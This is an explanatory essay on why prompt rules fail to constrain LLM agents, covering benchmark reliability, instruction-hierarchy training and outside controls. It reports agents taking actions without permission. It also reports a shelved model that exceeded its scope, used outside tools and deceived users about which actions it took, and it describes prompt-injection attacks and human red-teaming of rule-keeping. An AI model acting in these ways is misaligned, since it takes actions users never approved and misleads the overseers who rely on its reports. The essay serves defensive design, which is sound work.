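An operator who wants to know whether the model is safe might ask it to explain the rule about contracts. The model explains the rule clearly, with sensible examples. The operator infers that the model understands the rule, and then that it will enforce it.

An assistant's ability to explain a rule is weak evidence that it understands the rule, since agents have recited rules they had just broken. Even if the assistant understands the rule as well as a conscientious employee does, it won't necessarily enforce it.

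One reason is that the model can be wrong about the facts, as the PocketOS agent may have been. Suppose the rule allows a contract to go out once the legal department has approved it, and an email in Ana's inbox says the department has approved this one. The assistant can understand the rule perfectly and still not know whether the email is true. An employee could phone the legal department to check, but the assistant has only the text in front of it unless the software gives it an independent way to check.

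An instruction is enforced only if the model follows it every time, and the ability to understand it doesn't guarantee that. Bank employees understand that they may not take money from the vault, but banks still install time locks and require two people to open it. A time lock doesn't depend on anyone's understanding, so it keeps the vault shut outside opening hours no matter who asks or how good their reasons sound.

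### What 99.9% compliance amounts to

Suppose an assistant obeys its rules in 99.9% of its actions, and its errors are independent of each other. As in a long Tower of Hanoi solution, the chance of making no error in 1,000 actions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, so the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.632

or about 63%. The table gives the same probability for other rates.

| Compliance per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
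|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the risk of an error over 1,000 actions to 1%, the assistant must make no more than about one error in 100,000 actions. A busy assistant in a large company could take 1,000 actions in a morning.

Real errors are not independent. If the model always mishandles one unusual kind of request and handles everything else correctly, all the breaches will fall on companies that receive that kind of request, and a company that receives it daily will see a breach every day. This clustering lowers the probability of at least one breach, but the average stays at one per 1,000 actions.

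The calculation also assumes that the assistant's inputs resemble those used to measure the 99.9%. An attacker chooses the inputs, so the average is a poor guide to how the assistant will handle them. Unlike ordinary correspondents, an attacker has a reason to look for the one message in a thousand that the assistant mishandles, and can easily keep trying. An assistant that handles 999 ordinary messages correctly and then sends a contract to the one person who was trying to get it has still complied 99.9% of the time. A message that works once may also work again, including at other companies that use the same model.

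OpenAI has measured how much persistence helps attackers. For *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) paid 127 people to try to make models break simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, with bounties for success. Only 0.4% of attempts worked against the more robust of the two models tested, but the testers averaged 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7% of tasks. The paper seems to count each tester's attack on one type of rule as a separate task. If so, the share of rules that at least one tester broke was probably higher, which matters because a company has to worry about the most successful attacker.

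### How reliably agents follow stated policies

The best-known measurements of how well models follow a policy come from customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline. An agent receives the company's policy in its system prompt, talks to a customer played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change records. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer a permitted alternative. Each task has only one correct final database state, and a program checks whether the agent reached it and gave the customer the required information.

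They also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. For an agent that succeeds in three trials out of four, pass^1 is 3/4 and pass^2 is 3/6, or 1/2. The overall score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

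GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but fewer than 25% on all of eight attempts. Newer models do far better on tests of this kind. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks in τ²-bench, a 2025 successor, require the agent to refuse and others require it to act. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark's telecom tasks, which is still about seven failures per 1,000.

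Scores are much lower when the policy is long. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose products, procedures and rules are spread over 698 documents. The average task requires information from 18.6 of them. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The best score was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave agents the necessary documents directly, the best score was still only 39.7%, so finding the rules is only part of the difficulty.

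*τ-knowledge*, a page from Sierra, which maintains these tests, reports a later score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists more recent and higher scores, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% and Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. The best score has roughly doubled since March 2026, although the test conditions were not identical.

The next table compares success on one attempt with success on all of several attempts. The last column shows what the repeated score would be if a model had the same chance of success on every task. CAR-bench is a separate benchmark for agents that also reports repeated trials.

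| Model and test | One attempt | Every attempt | Every attempt, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 61.2% | under 25% (of 8) | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, simulated bank | 25.5% | 9.3% (of 4) | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5, simulated bank | 37.4% | 20.6% (of 4) | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, CAR-bench | 67% | 58% (of 3) | 30% |

The repeated scores for the 2026 models are far above the last column, so these models succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. A company that can find out which tasks are safe can restrict the agent to those. But an attacker who finds a task on which the agent consistently fails can count on it failing again.

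None of these scores measures how often the agent followed the rules. Yao and colleagues attributed about a quarter of 36 GPT-4o failures on retail tasks to wrong decisions about the rules or the domain. In most of the others, the agent gave a wrong detail or left part of a request undone. An agent can also break a rule and still pass a task, because the final database is the same. For example, it can issue a refund without asking the customer to confirm it.

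A model can complete some tasks with little help from the written policy. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because common sense was enough for most of the tasks it could do. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

The simulated customers are also mostly honest. *FraudBench* (2026) points out that the bank test measures whether agents can complete legitimate requests and gives little evidence of whether they can resist fraud.

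Agents can also do more than anyone asked. Sierra reports that many models take the correct actions in the bank test and then take others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. A more serious case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 after planning to release it in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. It carried out tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also deceived users more than its predecessor did, including about which actions it had taken.

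Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the difficulty of training a model to stay within scope. OpenAI also wants the model to keep working when a task gets difficult, and she describes a trade-off between the two. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness" but got worse at staying within scope.

### Training models to rank instructions

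A model's habit of distinguishing instructions from data can become very strong, which is the best reply to David C. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI propose training models to do this. They compare a language model to an operating system and observe that models treated every instruction as if it had full privileges, whoever wrote it. They propose that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more trusted source.

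OpenAI now ranks its own system messages highest, followed by those of the developer who builds the product, then the user's, and finally text that comes back from tools, such as web pages and emails. Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

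At each level, the model keeps only the replies that also satisfy the new instructions. If no remaining reply satisfies them, it ignores them. For example, the developer's rule removes every reply that sends a contract outside the company. Ana's request for a summary in French narrows the set further. An email that asks for the contract conflicts with the developer's rule, so the model ignores the request.

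If this formula is read literally, the model should comply when an email asks for something that no higher level has ruled out, such as a copy of next week's calendar, because the set isn't empty. A developer can prevent this by telling the model to follow no instructions in emails, so that every such request conflicts with a higher-level instruction. Otherwise, the hierarchy protects only against requests that someone thought to prohibit.

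To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues used simple rules that a short program could check, such as "output must be valid JSON" (a standard data format). Another model wrote messages to try to make the trained model break the rule, and it adapted as the trained model improved. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. Without these requests, the trained model resisted lower-ranked instructions slightly more, but its average helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

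The table shows the results for GPT-5-Mini.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the higher-ranked rule, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Passed OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Passed CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks that human testers broke | 36.2% | 11.7% |
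| Preferred to OpenAI's older model o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |

The fall in unsafe behaviour is the most impressive result, because the training tasks involved things like file formats and passwords, while the safety policies cover things like harassment and personal data. The model had learned to give more weight to whatever policy the system prompt contained. OpenAI's earlier work on training models to reason about written safety policies supports this conclusion.

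The perfect score on the internal prompt-injection test covers only a fixed set of attacks, and real attackers adapt. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished one, the attacker's success rate started low and rose steadily. Having a second copy of the finished model check each reply slowed the attacker and reduced human testers' success from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%. The two copies probably miss many of the same attacks, so adding the second helps less than an independent check would.

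The ranking is also harder for models to follow when it has more levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between many levels of authority. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 42.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 with only two levels. The researchers estimate that a score of at least 80% is possible, so errors in the test don't explain the gap. A large company can easily have more than two levels, for example if head office, a department, a manager and a customer all give the agent instructions.

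This training is worth doing because an assistant without it would be much easier to attack. But it protects less reliably than an operating system does. In an ordinary computer, the processor blocks a privileged operation from any program that lacks the privilege, whatever the program contains. Training only makes a model less likely to act on a low-ranked instruction, and the likelihood still depends on the wording.

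### What belongs outside the model

David C recommends safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Each safeguard makes the assistant less useful, though he gives no figures for how much.

The most basic control is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. David C favours a simple version from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing someone's text has its privileges reduced to what that person would have. While Ana's assistant is reading an email from a stranger, it should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do, which is very little. It can still show Ana a summary, but it can't open the contracts folder, even if the email leads the model to try.

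With this restriction, the assistant loses its tools in many of the situations where Ana wants help. She can't tell it to read a supplier's question, find the answer in the contract and send a reply, because that task combines outside text, private documents and a way to send messages. The restriction also has to last as long as the supplier's text stays in the model's input, so a long session that began with full access could end with almost none.

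Permission checks are a less drastic control, in which ordinary code examines each action the model requests and rejects any that break a rule. *τ-bench* enforces some rules this way and leaves others to the model. If an agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the software returns an error, so that rule holds however badly the model reasons. But the agent has to work out from the written policy how many bags the customer should pay for, and the software accepts whatever number the agent enters.

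Some rules, such as "refund no more than $100", are easy to enforce in code, but others, such as "be generous to customers who have had a bad experience", are not. A fixed limit also blocks the occasional $150 refund that a sensible employee would approve. And a check in code can't catch an action that is permitted but wrong, such as sending a contract to the wrong colleague.

Developers can also separate untrusted text from the model that has the tools. One model, with no tools, reads the email and can return only a few fixed items, such as a date, a time and a choice from a list of request types. Software checks the format of the result and passes it to a second model, which can act but never sees the email. A malicious email could still make the first model return the wrong date, but it couldn't pass on an instruction to send a contract, because the format has no place for one. For the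 same reason, the assistant can't handle reasonable requests that its designers didn't anticipate. Letting the first model pass on a free-text summary would make the assistant more flexible, but instructions could then get through again.

Marking outside text with special labels is a weaker measure, and all of the text stays in one model's input. David C accepts that labels make attacks harder, but they don't create an enforced boundary. He is more sceptical of filters that block known malicious phrases, since there are endless ways to reword a sentence.

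A person can approve actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a disk or paying an invoice, before the model takes them. If the model takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, approvals take nearly three hours. If only the irreversible actions need approval and there are 20 of them, approvals take just over three minutes. Fewer requests also make the check more effective, because people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Each request should show the command itself, as recorded by the software, since the model's description of it may be wrong. Companies can reduce approvals by making more actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes or keeping backups that the model can't delete.

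Controls outside the model can fail too, as PocketOS found with its access token, but people can inspect and repair them. If a programmer finds that a token allows too much, they can correct it, and the correction holds for every possible email. Training a model to resist one malicious message doesn't guarantee that it will resist others.

Instructions are still useful alongside outside controls. A model that ranks its instructions well will attempt fewer forbidden actions, so the controls will interrupt legitimate work less often. David C also suggests logging failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to refine their method and their early failures can reveal them. Those failures are easier to spot if the model rarely requests forbidden actions by mistake.

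A company can decide which rules need a control by considering how much harm a single breach would do. A prompt is an adequate place for a rule about tone, since an occasional rude email does little harm and no code could enforce politeness. A rule that protects the contracts needs a control that still works on the thousandth attempt. If the company can't build one without removing the access that makes the assistant useful, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.
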